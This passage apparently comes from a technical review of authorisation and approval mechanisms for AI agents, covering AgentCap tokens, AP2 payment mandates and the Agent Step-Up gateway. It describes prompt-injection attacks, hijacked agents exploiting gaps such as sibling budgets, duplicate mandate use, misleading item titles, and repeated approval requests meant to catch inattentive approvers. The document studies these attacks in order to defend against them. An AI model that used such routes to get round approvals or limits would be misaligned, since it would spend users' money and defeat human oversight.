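6. The agent holds a valid token for each prerequisite in the same session.
7. The new token would not create a forbidden combination with others the agent holds in that session.

The model declares the intent, so a model that has accepted an injected instruction can declare `pay_bill` for a fraudulent payment. The third condition is meant to catch this. The policy's author marks the user's instruction and certain application fields as trusted, and free text from documents and tools as untrusted. AgentCap records which values came from which source. It refuses the payment if the recipient's account number appears only in an untrusted document, but the payment can go ahead if the number also appears in the user's instruction.

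This makes some ordinary requests difficult. A user may ask the agent to pay an invoice without giving the supplier's account number. If the number appears only in the invoice and the policy treats invoices as untrusted, AgentCap blocks the payment. If the policy instead marks that field as trusted, a forged invoice with a new bank account gets through. The company needs a separate trusted list of suppliers' accounts, and the policy has to include it.

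An AgentCap token has no field for the recipient or the amount. AgentCap checks protected arguments before issuing the token, and the gateway later compares the call's action and resource with those in the token. Effect binding therefore depends on the wrapper forwarding the same arguments that the policy engine checked. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat the wrapper as trusted, so their guarantee does not cover attacks on it.

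Each denial also lowers the agent's trust score by 30% under the default settings. Starting from 0.8, three denials reduce it to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses its write permissions after the second denial and goes into the sandbox after the third. The published banking policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so even one denial would block payments. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to recover from a single denial. Such a slow recovery may be sensible after an attack but would be too harsh after an honest mistake.

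The rules can also conflict. AgentCap includes a program that checks the whole policy before deployment. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could obtain permission to delete a customer, because a prerequisite for that permission belonged to a combination that the policy prohibited.

### Sibling tokens and the parent's budget

An agent can delegate its AgentCap token to a helper in the same session if the policy allows it. Write *a* for the action, *r* for the resource, *b* for the call budget, *e* for the expiry and *d* for the number of further delegations allowed. The helper's token, marked with a prime, has to satisfy this rule:

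```
a' = a,   r' = r,   b' ≤ b,   e' ≤ e,   d' < d
```

The helper's token keeps the same action and resource, but its budget and lifetime cannot grow and its remaining delegation depth must shrink. This is less flexible than a macaroon, since the agent cannot narrow "transfers" to "transfers to Harlow Paper". When the helper makes a call, the gateway follows the chain back to the original token. At each link it checks the signature, checks whether anyone has revoked the token, and compares the limits with a snapshot of the parent's limits taken at delegation.

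The rule compares each child token with its parent but does not add up the budgets of siblings. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not state whether siblings share a budget or whether delegation reduces what the parent has left. If each token has its own counter, a supervisor with a budget of one payment could give three workers a budget of one each. The supervisor and workers could then make four payments in total, although every token satisfies *b′ ≤ b*.

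Further delegation makes the problem worse. If every agent delegates its full budget to *n* helpers, down to depth *d*, the total is:

```
total calls = b × (1 + n + n² + ... + nᵈ)
```

If each token has a budget of one call and each agent has three helpers, a depth of three allows 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 calls. The SPKI group had foreseen that a depth limit would not prevent this. AgentCap's gateway already checks each token's remaining budget, so it could deduct a helper's budget from its parent's, as Telescript did, or keep one shared counter for the original token.

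### Results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public benchmarks for prompt injection. AgentDojo runs an agent on tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with the attacker's instructions planted in material the agent reads. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 combinations of a task with an attack. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks, 544 aimed at stealing data and 510 at causing direct harm, such as an unwanted transaction. Each case begins after the agent has called the user's tool, and tests what the agent does next. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also built 51 cases without attacks from InjecAgent's 17 user tasks.

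They ran each benchmark with and without AgentCap, using the same model settings and attacks:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap | Change in tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
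| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | −5.9 points |

The reductions in successful attacks are large, but each figure comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. This matters most for the smaller differences in utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes. On AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, the losses of 3.1 and 7.2 points amount to three and seven tasks out of 97.

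The zeros for GPT-5.4 also depend partly on the model. When AgentCap used the same policy with GPT-4o, about 5% of the AgentDojo attacks still succeeded. Some of these attacks only needed the agent to write a particular reply, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. Others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or passed a value through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. An attacker who knew about these gaps could target them with any model, but the benchmarks' attacks were not designed to do so.

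Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the tools' specifications and the descriptions of the user tasks, then froze them before testing. They wrote no rules to match particular attacks, but they knew what the users would ask for, an advantage that a real deployment might lack. A company whose employees bring new tasks every day would probably refuse more legitimate calls or have to write broader policies.

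Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used AgentDojo to compare AgentCap with Progent, an earlier system that checks each tool call against a policy. AgentCap completed 78.35% of ordinary tasks and 74.88% under attack, against 68.04% and 59.64% for Progent. They also report fewer successful attacks with AgentCap. But a language model generated Progent's policies during the run, while people had written AgentCap's in advance. The generated policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls.

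Muruaga compared Progent with his own system, using handwritten policies for both, and found almost no difference. Neither system let any attack succeed in the areas he could compare, and Progent's utility was 1.6 points higher on average. This suggests that much of Progent's deficit against AgentCap may have come from how its policies were written. It does not settle how AgentCap would do in the same test, because Muruaga used a different model and compared Progent with a different system. His comparison also predates a Progent feature that automatically accepts changes that narrow a policy and requires explicit approval for those that widen it.

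### Harmful combinations of permitted actions

An agent may have good reason to read confidential documents and to send external email, but doing both lets it leak the documents. AgentCap can prevent an agent from holding both permissions at once. Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, instead records the types of action already taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination. The rule still applies after the agent's permission to read has expired.

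He proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome if every such outcome requires at least one pair of action types on the prohibited list, the list stays fixed, and the system checks actions one at a time. Without the last condition, one helper could start reading while another started sending, before either action appeared in the record. The proof is short because the main difficulty is writing a complete list. On InjecAgent, a complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of them succeeded.

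Some attacks avoid prohibited pairs by adding a step. An agent might read a confidential file, write its contents into a shared document and then send that document internally. Muruaga's system can block this by also prohibiting ordered sequences of three or more action types. It does not keep its record of actions across sessions, so it would not stop an agent that reads the file in one session and sends the document in another.

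He tested the system on AgentDojo, assuming the attacker already controlled the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, he inserted the call the attacker wanted. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, no attempt to send data or money out succeeded, compared with 75% to 100% without the system. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered records or bookings. These figures aren't comparable with AgentCap's, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao let the model decide whether to follow the attacker's instructions.

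Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the system. In fourteen, the attacker's action was the same type as one the user's task needed, such as creating a calendar entry. The other four deleted files, because the list did not prohibit reading followed by deleting. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of the direct-harm attacks also got through, since many needed only a single permitted action. Muruaga's system does not check the details of individual calls, so it would also need something like AgentCap's check on arguments.

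A prohibited pair can also block the user's own task. If the user asks the agent to read a report and email it to Alice, a ban on reading and then sending would stop the email. Muruaga lets a task's declared intent lift the ban on a particular pair before the session starts. But the ban then no longer stops an injected request to copy in Bob, because the two emails involve the same types of action. Even with such exceptions, the system reduced utility by 13.9 percentage points across AgentDojo's 949 combinations, averaged over three runs. When the test simulated human approval for actions that needed it, the loss was 8.6 points.

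### Limits attached to data

Another approach attaches the limit to the information instead of the agent. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the plan for a task from the data the agent handles, and tracks restrictions on where that data may go. Fides and RTBAS also use labels that record a value's source or sensitivity. With such labels, the report could be marked for Alice only, so the mail tool would not send it to Bob even though the agent has permission to send email. This is more precise than banning every email after the agent reads a confidential document, but someone has to assign the labels, and the labels have to survive when a model summarises or combines documents. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list tracking across summaries and stored memory as future work for AgentCap.

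### Withdrawing a token

The company may withdraw the purchasing agent's authority after the agent has created a helper's token offline. With macaroons, the helper's token has the same identifier as the agent's, so the payment service can reject both by refusing that identifier. Revocation is harder when many services check tokens independently, because each one has to be notified. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of delegated tokens and points to the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol for quickly notifying other services of security events.

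Birgisson and colleagues describe several ways to limit the delay. A service can issue macaroons that last only seconds, or keep its own list of revoked ones. A third-party caveat can require fresh confirmation from a revocation service before each request. The issuer can also split a credential into parts, so the holder has to collect them again before using it.

Short lifetimes work less well for fast agents. An agent that makes 20 calls a second can make 1,200 unwanted calls before a one-minute token expires. South therefore suggests limiting the number of operations instead of relying only on time. With a limit of ten calls, a revoked agent can make at most ten more, however fast it works. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin in which such a limit reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 120. The total across siblings still depends on whether they share the limit.

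AgentCap checks every link in the chain for revocation whenever a helper makes a call, so withdrawing the parent's token also stops the helper's next call. Anyone with the public key can check a token's signature offline, but the gateway needs up-to-date records to check for revocation. Kroehl's draft lets the issuer include a web address for checking revocation. If the address doesn't respond, the service must reject the envelope, with a possible exception for low-risk actions. An attacker who blocks the address cannot keep a revoked envelope in use, but can stop the agent from making legitimate payments.

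## Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

A mandate in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a signed record that the payment companies check before money moves. Unlike an AgentCap token, a mandate covers the payment's recipient and amount.

The mandates have changed since the launch. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes the original pair, an "intent mandate" for the shopper's instructions and a "cart mandate" for the exact item and price. The current version, in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Each can be open, setting limits on a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, covering one exact purchase.

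In 2026, Google released version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. Google said in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation was meant to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. A FIDO group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is writing specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and work from Mastercard. The details below could still change before FIDO publishes a standard.

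### Who signs and who checks

Suppose a user asks an agent for two concert tickets. The agent, which AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls the shopping agent, finds the tickets and drafts the mandates. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen in a wallet app, shows the user the drafts and signs them once the user agrees. The credential provider, typically a digital wallet, holds the user's card details and releases a payment token for the purchase. The merchant, here the ticket seller, uses a payment processor to handle the charge, and the card network and the user's bank (the issuer) approve or decline it.

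| Mandate | Main contents | Signed for | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and sellers | User | Merchant |
| Closed Checkout | The seller's exact offer | User if present, otherwise agent | Merchant |
| Open Payment | Limits on amount, payee, card and date | User | Credential provider, network, processor |
| Closed Payment | Exact amount, payee and card | User if present, otherwise agent | Credential provider, network, processor |

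The trusted surface may not use a language model, and every party has to run its checks in ordinary deterministic code.

A signature for the user may come from the user's own key or from a key held by the company that provides the agent. In the first arrangement, an outside issuer that the seller trusts gives the user a digital credential, and the user's wallet signs with it. In the second, the company asks the user for approval and then signs with its own key, so sellers have to trust every such company to ask properly. AP2 requires the company to keep this key inaccessible to the agent, which could otherwise use it to approve its own purchases.

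### Buying while the user is present

With the user present, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs an offer for two tickets at £95 each, £190 in total.
2. The agent picks one of the user's cards and drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate.
3. The trusted surface shows both to the user, confirms the user's identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs them.
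4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and gives the agent a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the seller, which checks that the mandate matches its latest offer.
6. The processor checks that the token covers the same offer, and the issuer approves or declines the payment.
7. The seller and the processor send back signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short value computed from the seller's offer that changes if anyone alters the offer. If the total rose to £210 after step 3, the hashes would no longer match and the seller would have to reject the mandate. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that European payment rules similarly require an approval code to be tied to the amount and payee.

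Programs can check the signatures, hashes, amount and payee without interpreting anything, but the user judges in step 3 whether these are the right seats. An ordinary online checkout gives the user much the same opportunity and, according to AP2's documentation, can often replace this procedure. Mandates add more when the user is absent.

### Two tickets under £200, bought later

Now suppose the tickets aren't on sale yet. The user asks for "two tickets to the Leeds concert, under £200, before 1 June" and wants the agent to buy them without asking again. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the user wants. The user approves this on the trusted surface, which signs two open mandates. In simplified form, they might look like this:

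```
Open Checkout Mandate
  sellers:     Northside Tickets, Leeds Box Office
  items:       2 of (LEEDS-STALLS or LEEDS-CIRCLE)
  agent's key: K7
  expires:     31 May

Open Payment Mandate
  amount:      GBP, at most 19999 pence
  payees:      Northside Tickets, Leeds Box Office
  card:        ending 4242
  pay by:      31 May
  reference:   hash of the open Checkout Mandate
  agent's key: K7
  expires:     31 May
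```

By this point the model has interpreted the request, taking £200 as the total and 1 June as the deadline for buying. AP2 does not specify how an agent should arrive at such limits, so the user has to catch any mistake on the confirmation screen.

| Instruction | Rule a program can check | Left to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | The quantities add up to two | Whether the seats should be together |
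| To the Leeds concert | Each item's identifier is on the list | Which identifiers belong on the list |
| Under £200 | The payment is at most 19,999 pence | Whether the user meant the total or the price of each ticket |
| Before 1 June | The payment date is no later than 31 May | Whether the date applied to the purchase or the concert |

When the tickets go on sale, the seller signs an offer for two at £190. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate with its own key and sends each with its matching open mandate. The seller checks the items, and the credential provider checks the amount, payee, card and date before it releases the payment token. Like the tokens described earlier, the closed mandates can only narrow what the user allowed.

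The open mandates also name the agent's key, so a copied open mandate, unlike a copied macaroon, is useless without that key. But an attacker who takes over the agent may be able to make its code sign with the key. AP2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another for a later version, so it has no equivalent yet of the purchasing agent's helper.

A user might also want seats near the stage, as in AP2's own example of an unattended purchase, but none of the standard constraints covers this. A developer can define a new type of constraint, such as a range of rows, and how to check it. A seller that doesn't recognise the constraint must treat it as failed, and the agent can then ask the user to approve the exact purchase. More detailed instructions therefore protect the buyer better, but they risk more interruptions until sellers support them. Business Standard's *Not just Search, Google's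 AI shift reshapes online shopping experience too* reports that Google said users would be able to choose which brands an agent may buy. But version 0.2 has no brand constraint, so the agent would have to list every acceptable product or the developer would have to define a brand constraint.

Developers can also misread the units of money limits. The specification defines the amount limit as a whole number of pence or cents, but one example in the documentation gives it as 100.50. A developer who copied that format and wrote 199.99 could set a limit of about £2, which would block every ticket. The specification does not state a unit for the separate budget constraint, which covers repeated purchases. If the agent's developer wrote 20000, meaning pence, and the credential provider read it as pounds, a £200 budget would become £20,000.

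### Buying the tickets twice

Both ticket sellers in the example are on the user's list. A hijacked agent could close the open mandates once with each of them, for £190 each time. Each purchase satisfies the limits on its own, but together they come to four tickets and £380.

AP2 forbids the agent to use the mandates again until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Ordinary code around the agent's key, outside the model's control, is supposed to enforce this. The credential provider may also refuse the second payment, but the specification does not require it to, which is a weakness in a protocol that treats every agent as a possible attacker. A credential provider that handles both payments is in a good position to detect the repetition, just as AgentCap's gateway is when sibling tokens are used. The budget constraint already requires someone to keep a running total, so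 requiring similar tracking for one-off purchases would be a modest change.

The rule can also hold up honest agents. If Northside Tickets never sends a receipt, the agent has to wait, even while Leeds Box Office still has seats.

Cancelling a mandate early also depends largely on the agent's side. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows and that the shopping agent let users manage the active ones. It does not define a message for telling every seller and credential provider to stop accepting a particular mandate. In Google's own version, users can cancel a purchase task only through its Gemini assistant, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini*.

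### Whose agreement counts

A card purchase requires the user to agree to the exact purchase or to the limits, the seller to make and complete the sale, the credential provider to release the token, the processor to accept it, and the issuer to approve the charge. Any of them can stop the payment. An adjudicator in a later dispute only receives evidence. The card network can handle the payment and later judge a dispute about it.

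Unlike a quorum, these parties each judge a different question. The seller, which wants the sale, checks whether its offer matches the Checkout Mandate. The credential provider checks the payment against the Payment Mandate. The issuer can decline a suspicious charge but has little reason to ask whether the seats are good. When the user is away, none of the parties who must agree has to consider whether the user would want these tickets.

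There can also be fewer independent authorities than roles, because AP2 allows one company to fill several or even all of the roles. If the company that provides the agent also runs the trusted surface, signs for the user and acts as credential provider, a single compromise could affect both the user's approval and the release of the token. The seller and the issuer would remain separate checks only if other companies filled those roles.

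Google now has a large test of such an arrangement. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, which Newsroom America (2026) dates to 17 November, announced that Gemini makes purchases through AP2 using digital tokens for Mastercard and Visa cards. The first release covered the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) reports that Google extended free access to Gemini's tasks to more than 190 countries in December, though not to the European Union, and that features vary by region.

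Users can set a spending cap in advance, and Gemini asks for confirmation or pre-approval before it buys. TecnoAndroid describes a page in Google Wallet that shows each task's budget, expiry date and permitted shops, which resemble the fields of an open mandate. The page is available only to adults in the United States. Google writes that Gemini "is designed to stay within your budget", but this doesn't make clear whether the credential provider enforces the cap, as AP2 requires, or the agent does. A cap that only the agent enforces would fail if the agent failed.

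Sellers have been slower to agree, and a valid mandate from the user doesn't oblige them to sell. Rijo's *Explaining UCP* (2026) reported in September that only 26 sites had adopted the Universal Commerce Protocol, the shopping standard that AP2 was designed to work with. According to Business Standard, Google named Amazon among the standard's supporters in May. But Engadget's *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts* (2026) reports that Amazon, United Airlines and Delta have banned shopping agents from their platforms. On some other sites, Gemini completes most of the purchase and then returns the screen to the user for the final click.

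### When the tickets fit the words but not the wish

Suppose a user wants to sit with a friend, but the mandate asks only for two tickets from a list that includes both the stalls and the circle. Northside Tickets offers a pair of seats for £190, one in each area and both behind pillars. AP2's suggested method for checking items would accept this pair, so the friends could end up sitting apart even though every signature is valid and every limit holds. A description elsewhere in the same documentation allows only one of the listed options to appear, so a seller that followed it would refuse the sale.

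The AP2 specification does not cover who bears the loss or how disputes are handled. It is meant to give payment networks evidence on which to base their own rules. This evidence would be useful in some disputes. If the seller sends different tickets from those in its signed offer, the offer is evidence against the seller. If the credential provider releases a token for £210, the signed limit shows that it should have refused.

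In the case of the badly placed seats, the seller and the payment companies can all show they did their checks. The buyer could blame the agent's provider for drafting a poor mandate, but the mandate doesn't contain the conversation in which the user mentioned the friend. AP2's designers want to keep such conversations private, so the buyer would need another record to prove the mistake. Google and Mastercard have developed a companion standard, Verifiable Intent, which they are also donating to FIDO. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes it as a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised. The log would help in this case only if it recorded the original request as well as the limits the agent derived from it.

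TecnoAndroid reports that Google Wallet does not handle refunds for purchases through Gemini and that buyers have to go to the seller or their bank. Google says the card's usual purchase protections still apply. The buyer loses the £190 if none of these leads to a refund.

A reasonable argument for this result is that the buyer saw and approved the limits, and chose to save time by not approving the final seats. The loss also can't exceed £200 unless someone uses the mandates twice. But the agent drafted the limits, and a buyer checking them on a phone screen may not notice that the seats don't have to be together. The agent's provider can see such mistakes across many users and change how the agent drafts mandates, and it would have more reason to do so if it bore some of the loss. It would also need protection against buyers who had just changed their minds, which again requires a reliable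 record of the original request.

### Attacks the mandates may not stop

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. They accept that injected text could lead an agent to buy a poor or even malicious product, but argue that the constraints still limit the damage. This is true of the amount and the payee, but an agent with a £200 cap could still spend £200 on a worthless ticket.

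The item titles on the confirmation screen are another weak point. Each item in a mandate has an identifier and a title, but the seller's check compares only the identifiers. A hijacked agent could draft a mandate that pairs the title "Front stalls" with the identifier for a restricted-view seat. The signature would then cover a description that was false when the user approved it. A trusted surface could prevent this by looking up the identifier in the seller's catalogue, but AP2 does not require that.

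Independent researchers have also looked at the systems around AP2. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) points out that AP2 relies on the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to pass messages between agents and on MCP to call tools, so a weakness in either can affect a purchase. The researchers turned their findings into a scanner that developers can run on their own AP2 systems. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) compares the specifications of AP2 and three other schemes, focusing on security relations that must stay consistent throughout a transaction. Such an analysis can find gaps in the specifications, but it can't show that a particular shop or wallet follows them.

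AP2 version 0.2 defends against some mismatches between stages. The Payment Mandate refers to one checkout, and each closed mandate refers to the open mandate behind it, so an attacker can't combine parts of different purchases. AP2 leaves the shopping protocol and the identification of trustworthy agents to other layers, so problems there need fixes outside AP2.

### Paying without a card issuer

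AP2's card payments differ from x402, a payment scheme from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, mainly in who has to agree. With x402, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent's software signs a transfer from a crypto wallet. The payment needs only the wallet's key and the seller's acceptance, not a card issuer's approval. This suits small automatic payments between programs, but it also means no issuer can reverse the charge if the agent buys the wrong thing. Unless the wallet has its own spending rules, someone who takes over the agent's signing key can spend everything in it. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that Google released an extension linking the two schemes, and AP2's published samples include an unattended x402 purchase. When the schemes are combined, the user's signed limits can apply to a crypto payment, but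 a buyer whose agent chose badly would still have to persuade the seller to send the money back.

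## Experiments on what an approval covers

AP2 ties a user's signature to one exact purchase. Agents also send email, delete files and run commands, and many products pause before such actions until somebody clicks "approve". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), a survey that Kodathala and colleagues cite, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on this kind of approval.

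Kodathala and colleagues tested how much protection an approval click provides. By their criterion, an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs.

The first half comes from multi-factor authentication, in which a user gives a password and a second proof, such as a code from a phone. The phone helps because someone who has stolen the password still doesn't have the phone. An agent that asks "shall I continue?" in its own chat and reads the answer there lacks that separation. The second half is effect binding, which macaroons permit but don't require. Stronger proof of identity doesn't replace it. Tsipursky points out in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* that a face scan confirms which employee is present but not what she agreed to.

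The study is a preprint by the people who created the design it recommends. It had no human subjects, and its approvers were language models or simulated people whose error rates the researchers assumed.

### The payment rule on amount and payee

The model for effect binding is a European rule for remote electronic payments. Article 5 of the technical standards, reproduced for the UK in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, requires a payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, generate an authentication code specific to both, accept the code only for that amount and payee, and make sure that any change to either invalidates the code. The standards call this dynamic linking.

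The rule does not specify a technology. The introduction to the standards in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) lists one-time passwords and digital signatures among the acceptable bases for a code.

Batches of payments are harder. A question to the EBA, the European Union's banking authority, concerned a single file with thousands of different account numbers. For a batch, the code must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Read literally, this requirement doesn't cover how the total is divided. If a purchasing agent's batch pays £400 to one supplier and £4,000 to another, swapping the two amounts leaves the total and the list of payees unchanged.

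Amount and payee describe a single payment fairly well, but they don't describe a command that deletes files or an email, where the harm may be in the text or the attachment. An approval for an agent's call therefore has to cover every detail of that call.

### From a tool call to a signed approval

The reference design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), puts a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and its tools. Take the purchasing agent's £1,200 payment to a new supplier, and suppose it needs one approval:

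1. The agent sends the proposed call to the gateway. It may add an explanation, but the gateway keeps this text out of the record that the user approves.
2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, which lists the tool, every argument and its type, all the recipients, the session and an expiry time. It also settles differences of spelling, for example by putting email addresses into lower case, so that one action has one description.
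3. The gateway's policy allows the call, refuses it or requires approval. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the standard form and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The user opens an approval page on a phone. The gateway draws the page from the stored form, so the amount and the account on the screen come from the call itself and not from the agent's account of it.
5. If the user agrees, a passkey signs the approval. A passkey is a signing key that stays on the user's device, which unlocks it with a fingerprint or similar check.
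6. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent sends different arguments this time, the gateway refuses.

The signature covers a value that the gateway calculates in two stages, using a standard hash function:

```
h = SHA-256(call in standard form)

c = SHA-256(label, h, reference number, one-time value, grant)
```

Changing any detail of the payment changes *h*, the digest of the call, and therefore *c*. The reference number and the one-time value tie the signature to this one approval. The last entry is empty unless the user ticks "allow similar", which creates a standing grant for later calls. A grant fixes the recipients and accounts, and can leave open only the amount, up to a cap, and some free text. It also limits the number of uses and the total, and has an expiry date. A grant therefore works much like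 the constraints in the earlier tokens, except that a person has signed it alongside a real example.

The approval screen names every recipient in its title, makes invisible characters visible, and puts the agent's explanation in a collapsed box marked as untrusted. These details matter because a passkey signs *c* without displaying it, so the user has to trust the page to show the call that matches *c*.

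Kodathala and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. The main guarantee, that a call runs only if the user approved that call, held under three assumptions: the user decides from the trusted part of the screen, only the device's owner can register the first passkey, and the approval page is honest. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack that broke the guarantee. The proof therefore assumes that people read the screen properly and does not show that they do.

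### Ten toolkits for building agents

Few companies will build a gateway of this kind from scratch. Most developers use a runtime, a toolkit that runs the agent and supplies the pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them. For nine they wrote test programs, with a stand-in for the language model so that its behaviour could not affect the results. They reviewed the tenth, OpenClaw, from its released code. Some toolkits have more than one approval mechanism and some properties could not be measured everywhere, so the totals differ:

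| Property | Mechanisms tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The call that runs is the call the user approved | 8 | 3 passed, 1 passed in part, 4 failed |
| One approval allows one execution | 7 | 2 passed, 5 passed in part |
| The toolkit limits the number of approval requests | 7 | None passed |

The general weakness was that what ran could differ from what the approver had seen or agreed to. By the researchers' reading of the documentation, none of the ten toolkits produced a signed record that an outsider could check afterwards. Most of them also run the approval code inside the agent's own process, which by definition fails the first half of the criterion.

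The audit tested default behaviour. A careful developer could store the approved call elsewhere and run only that copy, and new releases may change the results. The researchers did not test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, which are widely used commercial coding agents. AP2's signed mandates and an approval protocol in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit both passed the study's binding tests, so binding is evidently achievable.

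### Simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues built nine versions of the same gateway to separate the effects of binding, display and a second device. Most versions lacked one property or another. They ran 27,108 scripted trials. One simulated approver looked at the main fields of a request and missed differences at assumed rates, such as 20% for a small change in the name part of an email address.

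Four scenarios interfered with an action after the user had approved it. All four succeeded every time when the approval did not name the action, and none ever succeeded against ASU. The ASU result follows almost entirely from the design, because the gateway runs only its stored copy of the action. It depends little on how attentive the approver is.

The display is another matter. In a separate test the researchers replayed 609 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, with the agent falsely describing each harmful call as the one the user wanted. The success rate depended on whom they assumed was looking:

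| Simulated approver | Sees the agent's description | Sees the trusted screen with the agent's explanation | Sees the trusted screen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the request with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The 3% consists of actions that the policy allowed without approval. It is also a best case, since the approver in the first row compares the screen with a perfect rendering of what the task requires, which no person has. The result in the second row is a reason to consider leaving the agent's explanation off the screen. However, an approver may not understand an unusual but legitimate request without one.

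A version that showed only the payee and the amount, like older payment systems, did worse than the full screen. With honest descriptions and the approver who misses some differences, 20% of attacks succeeded against this version, compared with 6% against ASU. The gateway had bound every detail in both cases, but the approver couldn't object to details that weren't on the screen.

### Fifteen language models as approvers

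Some products already send approval requests to a language model, so here the study could test real approvers. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine vendors the user's original request and one proposed action, and asked each for a decision. Of the actions, 23 were harmful and 11 were "near misses", harmless actions with a feature that might look suspicious, such as an unusually large amount that the user had asked for.

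The models caught 30% of the harmful actions when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% with the trusted screen. Every model improved, with individual rates rising from 13–52% to 90–100%. Much of the gap arose because the descriptions lacked information the models needed. Some descriptions of harmful actions contained nothing wrong, and one was identical to the description of a harmless action, so a better model could not have told them apart.

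The models refused none of the near misses when working from the description and 16% when working from the trusted screen. The test materials used placeholders such as "report placeholder" for the contents of messages, and the screen displayed them. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the model gave the placeholder as the reason. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. Still, a real screen will sometimes show legitimate details that look odd to a reviewer. Refusal rates for near misses ranged from 0% to 39% across models.

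For these models, the agent's explanation did no measurable harm when the trusted fields were present. Removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The simulated approver who believes everything the agent writes may therefore be too pessimistic a stand-in for current models, though this result is not evidence about people.

### A second device and repeated requests

The phone made no measurable difference in the trials. A version that drew the same trusted screen on the agent's own machine, without a phone or a signature, matched ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons and in every AgentDojo test. The other three comparisons differed because ASU offered the "allow similar" grant.

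No trial let the attacker control the display on the agent's machine, so the trials could not measure the phone's value. The phone would still help if that machine were compromised, and the passkey gives a company evidence to show an auditor. A company that needs neither that protection nor that evidence may get most of the benefit from a trusted screen on the same computer.

In the scenario that produced the three differences, the grant itself lowered the success rate from 20% to 0% for the approver who misses some details. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% for a careless approver, because one careless click now also covered later uses.

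The other negative result concerns repeated requests, since an agent that keeps asking may eventually catch the approver not paying attention. ASU allows one pending request per session, merges identical ones and locks the requester out after three refusals. Repeated requests always succeeded against the simulated approver without these limits, and 45% to 60% still succeeded with them. The limits reduce the number of requests, but the approver can still mistakenly approve any that remain. Limits alone may therefore not be enough, though the percentages depend on the assumed error rates and are a poor guide to how often a real person would give in.

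### How closely people read the prompts

The evidence on humans has to come from other sources, and most of it is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests may deserve approval. It is more informative that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so the same people do object when they get a question worth thinking about.

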